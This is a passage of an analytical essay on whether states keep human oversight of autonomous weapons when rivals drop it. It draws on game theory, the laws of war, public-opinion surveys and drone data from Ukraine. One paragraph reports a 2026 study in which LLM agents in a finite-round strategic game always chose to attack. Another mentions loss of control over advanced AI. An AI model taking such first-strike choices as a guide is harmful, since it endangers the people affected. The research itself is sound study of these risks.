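Against a side that forgives violations with probability *g*, a rival that violates in every round would average 5*g* + 1(1 − *g*), which is below 3 when *g* is below 1/2. The stricter limit of one third therefore applies. If each side's moves go wrong 1 percent of the time, two sides that forgive at this rate average about 2.97, so they recover nearly all of the payoff that strict tit-for-tat loses.

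Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found something similar in a 1992 simulation. According to *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (2015), they let 99 randomly chosen strategies compete with one very close to tit-for-tat, and the more successful strategies became more common. Near-tit-for-tat eventually lost ground, and a generous version drove all the others to extinction. Frozen Evolution's *In the real world, where the players sometimes make mistakes* puts the generous strategy's rate of forgiveness at about 30 percent. People seem to behave similarly. In the experiments in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found that noise reduced cooperation when a partner followed strict tit-for-tat, and that generosity helped.

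The one-third limit on forgiveness holds only when *d* is nearly 1. At 0.9 the limit falls to 1 − 2/(3 × 0.9), or about 26 percent, and at 2/3 it falls to zero. A general staff also would not decide at random whether to retaliate. It would more likely overlook an isolated incident or ask for an explanation, and respond only to a pattern. But an enemy who knows this can present its violations as isolated incidents.

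Another strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its last move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. It recovers from a single accident within two rounds. But against a rival that always drops oversight, it returns to restraint every second round and gets the worst payoff each time. That is probably too great a risk for an army that doesn't know whether its enemy wants restraint.

### Morrow's model of the laws of war

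James Morrow, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, applied this reasoning to the laws of war. In draft chapters for IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009), a seminar series at New York University, he modelled a law of war as an agreement, made before the fighting starts, not to use certain strategies. Each side may use any other strategy. If either side uses a banned strategy, the other becomes free to use it too, and this threat enforces the agreement without a court.

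The threat is not enough on its own, because many different agreements could hold in this way and each side has to know which one is in force. Morrow called this shared expectation a "common conjecture". It covers what both sides will do while the agreement holds and after a violation. A treaty puts the expectation in writing, and a state that ratifies it tells its future enemies that it accepts the limit. Morrow therefore expected the most restraint where both warring sides had ratified the treaty, a prediction he later tested on the wars of the twentieth century.

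Mutual restraint is hard to enforce under a vague treaty. Morrow described how Geneva repelled an attack by the Duke of Savoy in 1602 and executed 13 prisoners within a day. The Genevans argued that the duke had not declared war, so the men were criminals with no right to be treated as prisoners of war. If rivals agreed to keep "appropriate" human judgment over weapons, each could make a similar argument about almost any drone. A limit so simple that both sides can see whether someone has broken it would leave less room for such arguments, but that kind of limit is much harder to define for human oversight.

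#### When violations come

The formal version, in Morrow (2009), in *Modeling Minutia*, represents a war as a series of battles that move the two sides back and forth along a line, with total victory for one side at each end. Either side can quit before a battle and give up the stakes. A violation raises the violator's chance of winning the current battle, but it also imposes costs on both sides. Without an agreement, a side violates when

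(value of winning this battle − value of losing it) > (cost of violating) / (added chance of winning).

Suppose the stakes of the war are worth 1, and a violation directly lowers the violator's payoff by 0.04 but raises its chance of winning the battle by 10 percentage points. The violation is worthwhile if winning the battle instead of losing it is worth more than 0.4.

If a violation is worthwhile at the start of a war, a side has no reason to wait, so violations should begin on the first day. If neither side gains from violating at the start, the temptation grows as a side approaches victory, because each battle then decides more. A late first violation should therefore come from the winning side. This suggests that human oversight is most at risk when a war opens, and that an army that intends to remove its officers from oversight will have prepared to do so before the war.

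Morrow also asked when the threat of one round of retaliation is enough to prevent a violation. The hardest side to deter is one that is a single battle from victory, because it faces no retaliation if it wins. Suppose such a side has a 60 percent chance of winning without violating, and retaliation would reduce its payoff by 0.2 if it loses. The expected punishment is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so it will violate if doing so brings a net gain of 0.10. If its chance of winning were only 50 percent and the other numbers were unchanged, the expected punishment would be 0.10, just enough to restrain it. Morrow concluded that the stronger side is more likely to break the agreement.

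Retaliation in kind also requires that both sides gain from violating. A side that doesn't gain has no credible threat, because retaliating would only hurt it. An army without drones that can attack on their own is in this position, which gives some support to Brecher and colleagues' proposal that the United States acquire such weapons as a deterrent. A state may also have moral objections to retaliating. Keohane noted that when adversaries hold very different ethical standards, one may be unwilling to behave as the other does, which makes reciprocity unattainable. A government that thinks machines should never decide to kill people can hardly threaten to let them do so. It would have to respond by other means, such as sanctions or more weapons for an ally.

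#### Soldiers and audiences

Governments do not commit most violations themselves, so Morrow added a model of soldiers who meet at random on the battlefield. Some would break the rules for their own benefit, and others only because they feared that the enemy would. Suppose 10 percent belong to the first group, and that obeying the rules while the enemy breaks them is 10 percent worse for a soldier than both breaking them. Morrow's equations then have three solutions, in which about 11 percent, about 89 percent or all of the same soldiers break the rules, depending only on what they expect the enemy to do.

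In this part of Morrow's model, soldiers act to protect themselves against the enemy they expect to meet, not to retaliate. Drone crews might likewise stop checking images because they believed enemy crews had stopped, even though both governments still required the check. Oversight would then erode reciprocally without either government ordering it. Commanders could punish the crews, but in the model they do so only if monitoring their own soldiers is easy enough. Logs of each approval might make it easy to find out whether an officer pressed the button, but not whether the officer looked at the picture first.

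Morrow mentioned audience costs as another means of enforcement but did not develop the idea in the part of the model that deals with retaliation. These are the costs a government incurs, with its own public or with other states, when it breaks a public promise. In the repeated game, an audience cost of 1 would reduce T from 5 to 4 and lower the threshold for *d* from 1/2 to 1/3. A cost of 2 would remove the temptation. But a government incurs the cost only if someone finds out and cares, and for a near-decisive strike, a cost of 1 lowers the threshold only from 0.75 to 0.71.

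*Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of Morrow's 2014 book on the subject, points out that what a state reveals by ratifying a treaty becomes outdated. Almost every state has signed the Geneva Conventions of 1949, so a signature is little guide to a government that came to power decades later. Chilton also inferred from Morrow's theory that pressuring reluctant states into ratifying new treaties would be a mistake, since their signatures would then reveal less. If that is right, the open refusal by China, Israel, Russia and the United States to sign the 2026 declaration on military AI was of some use, because their rivals at least know not to rely on it.

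### A war with no long future

The main objection to this argument is that a war may not last long enough for retaliation to matter. If both sides know which round will be the last, neither has a reason for restraint in that round, since no retaliation can follow. They then have no reason for restraint in the round before, because it won't change what happens in the last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* shows how this reasoning, called backward induction, extends to the first round, so neither side ever shows restraint.

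Knowing the game would end did have this effect on AI agents in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026). The agents repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ended the game. When the number of rounds was finite, every game ended in conflict. In a version where the agents could communicate, conflict broke out in 42.5 percent of games. But because the victim could never retaliate, the experiment is evidence about fear of a first strike more than about reciprocity.

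Real wars rarely have a known last round, and even a little doubt can make restraint rational again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a player who sees a slight chance that the other will cooperate "irrationally" may have reason to cooperate too. It adds that people behave much the same in long games of fixed length as in games with no fixed end, except in the last few rounds. But this addresses only the problem of a known end. A general who expects to win next week may still abandon restraint, because the enemy will soon be unable to respond.

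The objection is therefore more serious when dropping oversight may itself end the war. Suppose it has a chance *w* of doing so before the rival can respond, and that the winner then gets 5 in every later round. Restraint holds when

(1 − *d*)T + *d*[*w*T + (1 − *w*)P] ≤ R.

Restraint can survive a *w* as high as 44 percent when *d* is 0.9, but only about 17 percent when *d* is 0.6. Removing officers from ordinary drone attacks probably keeps *w* far below both limits. The autonomous attack near Bakhmut, for example, did not decide the war. For a surprise attack on an enemy's command system or nuclear forces, *w* could be much higher.

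Writers on advanced AI have mostly studied the case where one side could gain a decisive advantage. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two governments that agree to pause their AI programmes, and assumes that a side which breaks out undetected for long enough can no longer be punished. Inspectors therefore have to find the violation before that point, whereas the detection formula above lets them find it in any later round. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage could signal that it won't exploit it. If the state cannot convince its rival, the rival may start a war while it still can. So the lack of a long future can tempt the losing side, too, to act first.

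In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same assumption. They argue that a race to build AI far beyond human ability would risk a great-power war, loss of control over the AI and a dangerous concentration of power at home. States that understood this would prefer mutual restraint to racing, and would race only if they expected others to. In that case T is below R, and restraint needs enough trust or verification but no future punishment. The argument could apply to handing nuclear decisions to machines, but it is less convincing for drones at the front, where an army that removes its officers from decisions takes on much smaller risks.

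Relations with other states can restrain a side that is about to win and has nothing more to fear from its present enemy. Keohane distinguished specific reciprocity, in which two partners exchange things of equal value, from diffuse reciprocity, in which cooperation depends on the wider group continuing to function. A state that destroys one enemy with autonomous weapons still has other rivals, who will have watched it and can prepare to do the same. Its allies may become less willing to share intelligence or bases. These consequences do little to restrain rulers who expect to lose power, or their lives, if they lose the war, because for them *d* is close to zero.

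## The case that a state should keep oversight whatever its rival does

Rulers who do not fear retaliation will keep human oversight only for reasons that do not depend on the enemy. People who think a state should keep oversight whatever its rival does argue that commanders want weapons that do what they intend, that a person should decide whether another person dies, and that the laws of war bind an army even when its enemy ignores them.

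In terms of the earlier payoff tables, they think the numbers undervalue oversight. Suppose keeping it is worth *v* more to a side than the tables allow, whatever the rival does. In the stag hunt, keeping oversight then earns 4*p* + *v* on average, where *p* is the chance that the rival keeps it too. Dropping it still earns 2 + *p*, so keeping is better when

*p* > (2 − *v*)/3.

In the stag hunt and the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a side does best to keep oversight if *v* is above 2, even when it is certain that its rival will not. In deadlock, *v* must be above 4. Even at *v* = 1, the trust needed in the stag hunt falls from two thirds to one third, so the two governments that dropped their rules at 64 percent would have kept them. Accepting only part of this case can therefore make a government less likely to join in reciprocal erosion.

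A state that keeps oversight unconditionally gives up the threat to drop it. In a stag hunt the state doesn't need that threat, because a rival that is sure the state will keep oversight does best to keep it too. But in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a rival that faces no retaliation can drop oversight and get a payoff of 5 in every round instead of 3, so the state would need some other way to punish it.

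### What commanders want from a weapon

An army's drones do not get better at telling friend from enemy when the other army removes human oversight from its own weapons, so a commander who worried about their mistakes before has the same reason to worry afterwards.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) used a mistake made in Afghanistan in August 2009 to argue for human judgment. Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers. Twenty hours into a battle, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers reported movement and a machine-gun team confirmed it, so Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded.

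The human in this case got it wrong, and Ramos accepted that AI might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. But Ramos still wanted AI to inform the decision, not make it. In close combat on the ground, someone has to work out what people intend. A figure at a window may be hanging up laundry or preparing to shoot. Ramos thought autonomous weapons might work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are less confusing.

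The story seems to be better evidence about responsibility than about accuracy. Ramos immediately told the commander whose decision it had been, so the commander knew whom to ask and what information had misled the platoon. If software had picked the target, engineers might have needed weeks to find the cause, while every other copy had the same fault.

But an officer's approval is only one way to make a weapon do what its commander intends. Others are testing the weapon and confining it to a small area for a short time. The enemy's choice also matters more than this argument implies, because waiting for approval does more harm against a faster enemy. How much more depends on how accidents and combat performance compare with and without the officer.

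### Whether a person must decide to kill

Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, held that a machine "cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision" to use force, even if it is more accurate than a person. He wanted a human to decide afresh each time. The philosopher Robert Sparrow considers autonomous weapons evil in themselves because they violate the respect due to an enemy's humanity. If either is right, the rival's conduct is irrelevant, because an enemy soldier has the same claim to a human decision whether or not that soldier's own army uses such weapons.

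Heller, a professor of international law, rejects these arguments in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. Heller says that autonomous weapons carry out targeting rules that people gave them and decide nothing themselves, so a person has already decided to kill. Heller also thinks that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls anger. Real soldiers are often biased, frightened or exhausted, and Heller expects autonomous weapons to eventually comply with the laws of war better than real soldiers do.

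The point about who decides is a good reply to anyone who thinks no human is involved, but it doesn't quite address Heyns's objection. Heyns wanted someone to decide about each particular vehicle and the people in it, while an officer who tells a drone to attack a certain type of vehicle has decided only about a category.

Heyns's moral argument can favor keeping human oversight even when it leads to more deaths. Suppose that officers who check every target would wrongly kill twelve civilians in a campaign, and that machines would wrongly kill eight. A government that agreed with Heyns would keep the officers and accept four more civilian deaths because of how the decisions were made. Many people would object that saving lives matters more. But the moral argument is the only one of the three that would still hold if the machines improved greatly. If they became more reliable than officers,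 commanders would have less reason to want officers involved, and lawyers probably would too.

Heller is most persuaded by a different objection, that replacing soldiers with machines reduces casualties and so makes it easier for democracies to go to war. Most weapons of the past century had the same effect, but Heller thinks critics understate this danger. Voters who worry about it have a reason to want restraint from their own government whatever other governments do.

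### How the law stopped depending on the enemy

Older treaties on the laws of war made restraint conditional. Under Article 2 of the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, the rules applied only between states that had joined the treaty, and only if every state fighting in the war had joined. Lawyers call this the *si omnes* ("if all") clause. If a state that had not joined the treaty entered the war, even a small ally with hardly any army, the rules no longer bound any of the others, even when they fought each other.

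States later abandoned the condition. Article 82 of the 1929 convention on prisoners of war required its parties to respect it "in all circumstances". The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 use the same phrase in their shared first article, known as Common Article 1. Under Common Article 2, the conventions still bind their parties towards one another even if another state in the war has not joined.

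An enemy that has joined a treaty may still break its rules. In ordinary treaty law, a serious breach by one party can entitle another to suspend or end the agreement. If one state stops delivering the water it promised, for instance, its neighbour may be able to stop paying. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) provides this right, but its fifth paragraph excludes provisions in humanitarian treaties that protect people. Without this exception, prisoners could lose their protection because of a breach they did not commit.

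States also restricted reprisals, which are otherwise unlawful acts done to make an enemy return to the law rather than to take revenge. A reprisal must stop once the enemy complies. The Geneva Conventions ban reprisals against prisoners, the wounded and civilians in enemy hands. A 1977 protocol to the conventions extends the ban to civilians generally, although the United States has not joined it and is cautious about whether customary law contains so complete a ban. The reprisals that remain are mostly those against enemy forces, such as using an otherwise unlawful weapon, unless a treaty forbids that too.

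A future treaty on human oversight could stop restraining the other parties once one state broke it. Suppose states agreed that no drone may attack people without a person's approval, and one of them broke the agreement. If the treaty was humanitarian, the Vienna Convention would stop the others from suspending the provisions that protect people. If it was an arms control treaty, they might be free to suspend it. Even under a humanitarian treaty, a state might claim the right to send unapproved drones against enemy soldiers as a reprisal. Drafters who wanted the rule to hold after a first violation would have to address both suspension and reprisals in the text.

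### Whether oversight is a duty or a means

The laws of war require armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians, to refrain from attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians, and to take precautions. Having an officer examine an image before a drone attacks is one way to meet these requirements, although no treaty in force requires a person to approve each attack.

The 1977 protocol places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which suggests that people have to be involved, and the drafters presumably had human beings in mind. But the text leaves open how specific or recent the decision must be. A commander who sends drones into a marked zone for an afternoon has also planned an attack and decided on it.

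Heller argues that complying with the law takes much less human understanding than critics assume, and prefers "meaningful human certification" to "meaningful human control". Certification puts the human check before the weapon's use. Governments also disagree with one another, which makes a settled duty hard to find. Heller counted at least 70 states, including the United States and Britain, behind a 2022 joint statement on autonomous weapons, but they differed over what meaningful human control requires. UBC's *The Future of Warfare* describes national positions ranging from a pre-emptive ban to continued development under existing law.

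If oversight is only a means, the rules against reciprocity protect it only indirectly. Suppose an army removes its officers because its rival has done so, and its drones then attack ambulances they mistake for military trucks. The army cannot excuse those attacks by pointing to its rival. But if the drones do as well as the officers did, removing the officers breaks no rule and needs no excuse. Nor is it a reprisal, since a reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act. So although the law forbids an army to make indiscriminate attacks because its rival has, it probably doesn't forbid removing human oversight for that reason.

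### Peeler's case that reciprocity survives

In *The Persistence of Reciprocity in International Humanitarian Law*, Bryan Peeler, a political scientist at the University of Manitoba, doubts that states have given up reciprocity even for prisoners of war, where the treaties seem clearest. He argues against the view, which the lawyer Theodor Meron made prominent, that humanitarian law has become "humanized" and that states must obey it regardless of what their opponents do.

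Peeler distinguishes legal reciprocity, which is a treaty condition such as the *si omnes* clause, from strategic reciprocity, which is a policy a government can adopt whatever the treaty requires. The government may answer a violation with a violation, or protect enemy fighters when it has no legal duty to, hoping the enemy will do the same. On this account, disputes over who legally counts as a prisoner of war are often really disputes over which of these policies to follow.

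Peeler also thinks that states kept some reciprocity inside the treaties. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished primary rules, which impose obligations, from secondary rules, which in Peeler's usage determine when those obligations apply. For example, the duty to treat prisoners of war humanely is a primary rule, and a rule about which captured fighters qualify as prisoners of war is a secondary one. A government whose enemy persistently breaks the law can use the secondary rule to deny captured fighters that status without suspending any treaty.

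Human oversight could erode in the same way. After its rival loosened oversight, a government might keep its rule that a person must approve every attack by an autonomous weapon, but narrow its definition of an autonomous weapon so that the rule covered fewer drones.

Meron's supporters point to Vietnam, where the United States treated captured Viet Cong as prisoners of war although the Viet Cong did not follow the Geneva Conventions. They regard the Bush administration's refusal to do the same for Taliban and al-Qaeda detainees after 2001 as a break with practice. Peeler replies that reciprocity explains both decisions. The North Vietnamese and the Viet Cong held American prisoners and could mistreat them in return, whereas a group that holds few Americans can do little in return. Peeler also rejects the explanation that Bush's officials simply hadn't absorbed the law's values, since they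 appealed to those values and had argued for years that fighters who ignore the law should not get prisoner-of-war status. Peeler answers those who rely on the text alone by arguing that state practice matters to what a treaty means. Even the Red Cross commentary on the conventions leaves their authentic interpretation to the states that joined.

This is a plausible explanation of American policy, but it rests mainly on two wars fought by one country, which differed in many ways besides the number of American captives. *Order within Anarchy*, Morrow's book on the laws of war, offers some broader support. It found that both compliance and reciprocity were stronger in twentieth-century wars when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. But this does not show that states are entitled to make their restraint conditional, because a duty can still bind a government that has broken it.

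Peeler's more recent writing uses a much broader idea of reciprocity. *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* (Lieber Institute, 2025) gives three reasons for its survival: states expect some benefit from complying, the law contains ideas of fairness, and governments justify restraint by the respect they hope to receive for it. Peeler counts even the principle that a wounded soldier deserves care "regardless of nationality" as a statement of reciprocal fairness. If reciprocity includes that, it is hard to think of any compliance that would count against the theory. A rival's choice matters only if a state's restraint depends on it, and a state that keeps oversight to retain its allies' respect would keep it whatever its enemy did.

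The Lieber Institute's *Reciprocity Without Retaliation* (2026) has a similar difficulty. Peeler writes that the ban on reprisals reworks reciprocity without abolishing it, and that the US Supreme Court put reciprocal restraint into legal doctrine in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006). The court held that Common Article 3, which sets minimum protections, applied to a conflict with a non-state group. This looks more like evidence for Meron's side, because the detainees were protected without their organisation having to offer anything in return. Peeler's example of John McCain, a senator and former prisoner of war, is better. McCain wanted the United States to obey the law even when its enemies did not, partly out of self-interest, to preserve its own claim to decent treatment.

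### Whether the public supports unconditional restraint

Campaigners can also argue from the Martens Clause that human oversight is already a duty. The clause, found in treaties on the laws of war, appeals to the "public conscience" where the treaties have no specific rule. If people think it wrong for machines to kill without a human decision, autonomous weapons might be unlawful even without a new treaty. Public opinion also matters politically, because an elected government may struggle to keep its officers in the loop if voters want to match the enemy.

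The political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans in 2013 and found that most, including most military personnel, opposed autonomous weapons. Carpenter described the results in Duck of Minerva's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), which criticised a new experiment by Michael Horowitz. Horowitz had asked a version of the same question but told some respondents more, for example that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than others. He explained in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that he had used a convenience sample, not a representative one. Without the extra information, his respondents opposed the weapons, as Carpenter's had. Support rose significantly when the weapons seemed more necessary. In a talk reported in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*,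 Horowitz said that moral qualms "go away" once people hear that adversaries are already developing and deploying the technology.

Carpenter objected that information about a weapon's usefulness does not measure what people believe is right. Horowitz answered that the experiment tested how firm the opposition was, not what the public conscience required. Firmness is what matters for reciprocal erosion, because a commitment to keep oversight whatever the rival does is worth little if it disappears when the rival acts.

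The closest thing to a replication is *AI on the Battlefield?* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025), a survey of 2,500 people in the United States. Respondents were more supportive of lethal autonomous weapons when told that rivals were already developing them, and also when told that allies were. Fear of an enemy can hardly explain the response to allies, so some people may have concluded that the weapons were becoming normal.

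In a Gallup survey reported in Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, Americans' support for developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons rose from 39 to 53 percent when they were asked to suppose that other countries had developed them first. Opposition fell from 48 to 32 percent, so at least a third of the original opponents stopped objecting. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025, and strong support rose by 13 points to 25 percent, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). However, Gallup asked about developing weapons, and a country can develop them without letting them attack unsupervised. In a February 2026 poll of 1,976 American adults, reported in ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 49 percent favoured researching AI-controlled weapons without deploying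 them, and only 21 percent favoured deployment.

People may have no settled view of a new weapon, so the treatment of prisoners is a better test of whether they accept restraint unconditionally. In *A Clash of Norms?*, Chu (2019) ran survey experiments in the United States and found that people's preferences depended on how the enemy behaved. The effect was largest among those who believed the United States was legally committed to treating prisoners humanely. They seem to have understood the law as a bargain, which is nearly the opposite of a duty that holds "in all circumstances". In *Essays on liberal norms, public opinion, and the law of war*, Chu (2018) concluded that knowing the law can make people more willing to endorse violations in return.

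Earlier experiments had missed this effect, which Chu traced to control groups that were told nothing about the enemy. If people in such a group assume that the enemy abuses prisoners, they will answer much like people who were told so, and the enemy's conduct will seem not to matter.

*The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, a 2015 survey experiment by Chilton, found qualified support for the idea that democracies may comply with the laws of war when they expect reciprocity. An earlier design of Chilton's, in *Using Experiments to Study the Influence of International Law*, shows how such a survey can give restraint a downside. Respondents read that rebels attacking an American ally had taken shelter among civilians. The president either stopped the bombing, and the ally's government fell, or continued it, and civilians died. Some respondents were also told that failing to distinguish civilians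 from fighters violated international norms or treaties that the United States had signed. They then rated the president's decision on a seven-point scale. This version did not vary the enemy's conduct, so it could test whether people would support restraint despite its consequences, but not whether their support depended on the enemy's restraint.

Not all the evidence supports reciprocity. Wallace's *Condemning or Condoning the Perpetrators* used surveys from several countries that had experienced war and found that people who knew more about the laws of war were less likely to support abuses, especially of prisoners. This was a correlation, so those people may have been more humane to begin with, but the respondents had experience of war that Chu's American respondents mostly lacked. *Breaking Bad* also examines how survey experiments can prime Americans to support war crimes, creating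 some of the willingness they measure.

Some opposition to autonomous weapons seems to be principled. In two American surveys, reported in *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) found that moral conviction was common, although some people's views depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. In an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, described in Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk of hitting the wrong target changed support, but whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. The second result mildly supports the case for one-sided restraint, but the experiment did not vary whether the enemy itself used autonomous weapons.

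*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the largest recent survey, in which 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, rated six military uses of AI in January 2026. In every country the least popular was a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention, but its average rating fell below the middle of the seven-point scale only in Britain, at 3.89. People who objected in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were less supportive of this system, but their objection hardly affected their view of the six uses overall. People who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may expect adversaries to build military AI anyway and fear being without it. The survey cannot confirm this, but it would be the same reasoning that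 leads governments to follow a rival.

People can want to match a rival and still support limits. In the experiment by DiGiuseppe and colleagues, competition from other countries made people more willing to have the weapons but did not change their support for global cooperation to restrict AI on the battlefield.

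## Whether removing the human gives a military advantage

Keeping officers in a decision puts a state at a much greater disadvantage in some tasks than in others, so the pressure to follow a rival that removes them also varies. Waiting half a minute for human judgment can make a missile battery useless, but make no noticeable difference to a week of planned air strikes. The mistakes an officer might catch also vary in seriousness, from a wasted drone to a nuclear war.

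### Missile defence

Suppose a radar detects a ballistic missile 60 kilometres away, approaching at 1.5 kilometres a second. It will land in 40 seconds. If the interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach it, the crew has 20 seconds to decide, and an approval that takes 30 seconds comes too late. Adding officers would not help, because they would all have the same 20 seconds.

The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 tested this in combat. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot batteries had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

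The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes on radars, and that the jet's identification transponder had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. The board's list of contributing factors included classification criteria that were too broad and training that taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. On 2 April a Patriot brought down a US Navy F/A-18, and US Central Command found that the system had misidentified it as an enemy missile.

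A person approved the shot at the Tornado, so that accident is weak evidence about what happens when nobody does. The crew had a minute to decide whether to fire but little information to check the software against, because their battery lacked the communications equipment to see the wider picture of the airspace. The Defense Science Board thought the Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq never launched one, and coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The loss of two friendly aircraft looks like a low error rate when compared with the number of sorties, but much worse when compared with the nine missiles the Patriots faced. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control rather than removing them.

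Slower targets leave operators far more time. An Iranian-designed Shahed attack drone, flying at roughly 180 kilometres an hour, takes 20 minutes to cover the distance the missile covers in 40 seconds. In a press report reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2026), a Ukrainian pilot testing an interceptor drone flew it towards a decoy until the shape was clear on the screen, told the software to follow, and pressed a button to attack. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said a company had automated 95 percent of the interception process, but that its system took over only after an operator had selected the target and authorised the engagement.

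Ukrainian figures for interceptor success rates differ. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) puts the rate at over 60 percent of missions. A photo caption in *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by the Ukrainian state outlet UNITED24 Media, gives "as high as 95%" with AI assistance, presumably a best case. Neither figure shows whether interceptors would do better without human authorisation.

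### Drones that steer themselves to the target

Most of the evidence from Ukraine concerns last-mile guidance. The pilot flies the drone until the target is in view, places a cursor on it and locks on, and software on the drone steers the rest of the way. This avoids the delay in the radio signal, which can lag by two to three seconds, long enough for a truck travelling at 64 kilometres an hour to move 36 to 53 metres. It also helps against portable jammers, which cut the link within 200 to 300 metres of whatever they protect, because a drone that locks on from outside that radius no longer needs the link.

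The best available figures on hit rates come from CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which is based on dozens of interviews. Strikes succeeded about 10 to 20 percent of the time without the guidance and 70 to 80 percent with it. Interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on these numbers, but they were estimating rather than counting recorded missions, and some of them make the equipment.

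The gain also depends on the pilot's skill. Operators told CSIS that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time, so guidance would roughly double their success rather than increase it fivefold. In a Reuters story carried by The Christian Science Monitor, a Ukrainian official gave the same range for most units in 2024, with new pilots as low as 10 percent, and predicted about 80 percent with AI. DroneXL (2026) reported a similar figure for the Bumblebee drone, over 70 percent direct hits, from the manufacturer's sales pamphlet.

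Some users are much less impressed. In The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025), a Ukrainian captain and other technicians described AI-enhanced weapons as brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. A drone operator told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "raw, unfinished tech" that handled moving vehicles badly on rough ground. These accounts are consistent with the high hit rates if guidance mostly helps beginners and pilots who are being jammed, and adds little for a good pilot with a clear signal.

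An army can also counter jamming while keeping the pilot in control to the end. Russia attached its drones to fibre-optic cables, which radio jammers cannot affect. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a Ukrainian AI executive, told Euromaidan Press that this had proved far more effective than AI-based targeting. That is one person's judgment, and cables have their own limits, but their use means that jamming alone does not force an army to let machines choose targets.

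#### How many are in use

Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly two million it built that year. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, estimated that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance. Breaking Defense (2025) called this "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power", which looks too high. If half of a fleet becomes four times as likely to hit, the same number of drones would get 2.5 times as many hits.

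Ukraine seems to have fallen well short of that goal. One company, NORDA Dynamics, had delivered more than 50,000 guidance modules by the end of 2025, but The New York Times found that drones under full human control were still far more common and caused most battlefield wounds.

The larger change came in 2026, with drones that fly beyond the front to attack supply routes. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that AI guidance reached short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and these longer-range ones the following spring. A defence source told Janes (2026), a publisher of military intelligence, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 of one type, the Hornet, in three months, most of them with AI guidance. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, cited 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles that analysts assessed in May. These two figures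 can't be used to calculate a hit rate, because they cover different months and areas, and analysts see only some of the strikes.

Ukraine's defence ministry counted 105,800 successful drone strikes of all kinds in January 2026 and 200,218 in June (The Kyiv Independent, 2026). AI guidance may have contributed to the increase, but the ministry also doubled its spending on drones.

#### What the person still decides

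Almost all of the measured gain comes after a person has chosen the target. CSIS defines last-mile guidance as what happens once the operator has confirmed the target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from June 2025, likewise found that drones with machine vision could lock on to a target but could not tell targets apart without people. CEPA's *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* describes a commander ordering a strike on a vehicle about 20 kilometres away, with the drone staying locked on when the connection becomes patchy. The 70 to 80 percent figure compares human steering with machine steering after a person has chosen the target, so it doesn't measure the effect of letting the machine choose. It can easily be mistaken for evidence that removing the human works, because reporters use "AI drone" both for drones that steer themselves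 to a chosen target and for drones that choose their own.

Removing the human does mean losing the chance to call off the attack. NORDA's first modules could attack alone from 400 metres, and by summer 2025 its modules could do so from 2,000. At an assumed speed of 20 metres a second, this lengthens the unsupervised part of the flight from 20 seconds to 100 if the link fails, which is long enough for an ambulance to pull up beside a targeted truck.

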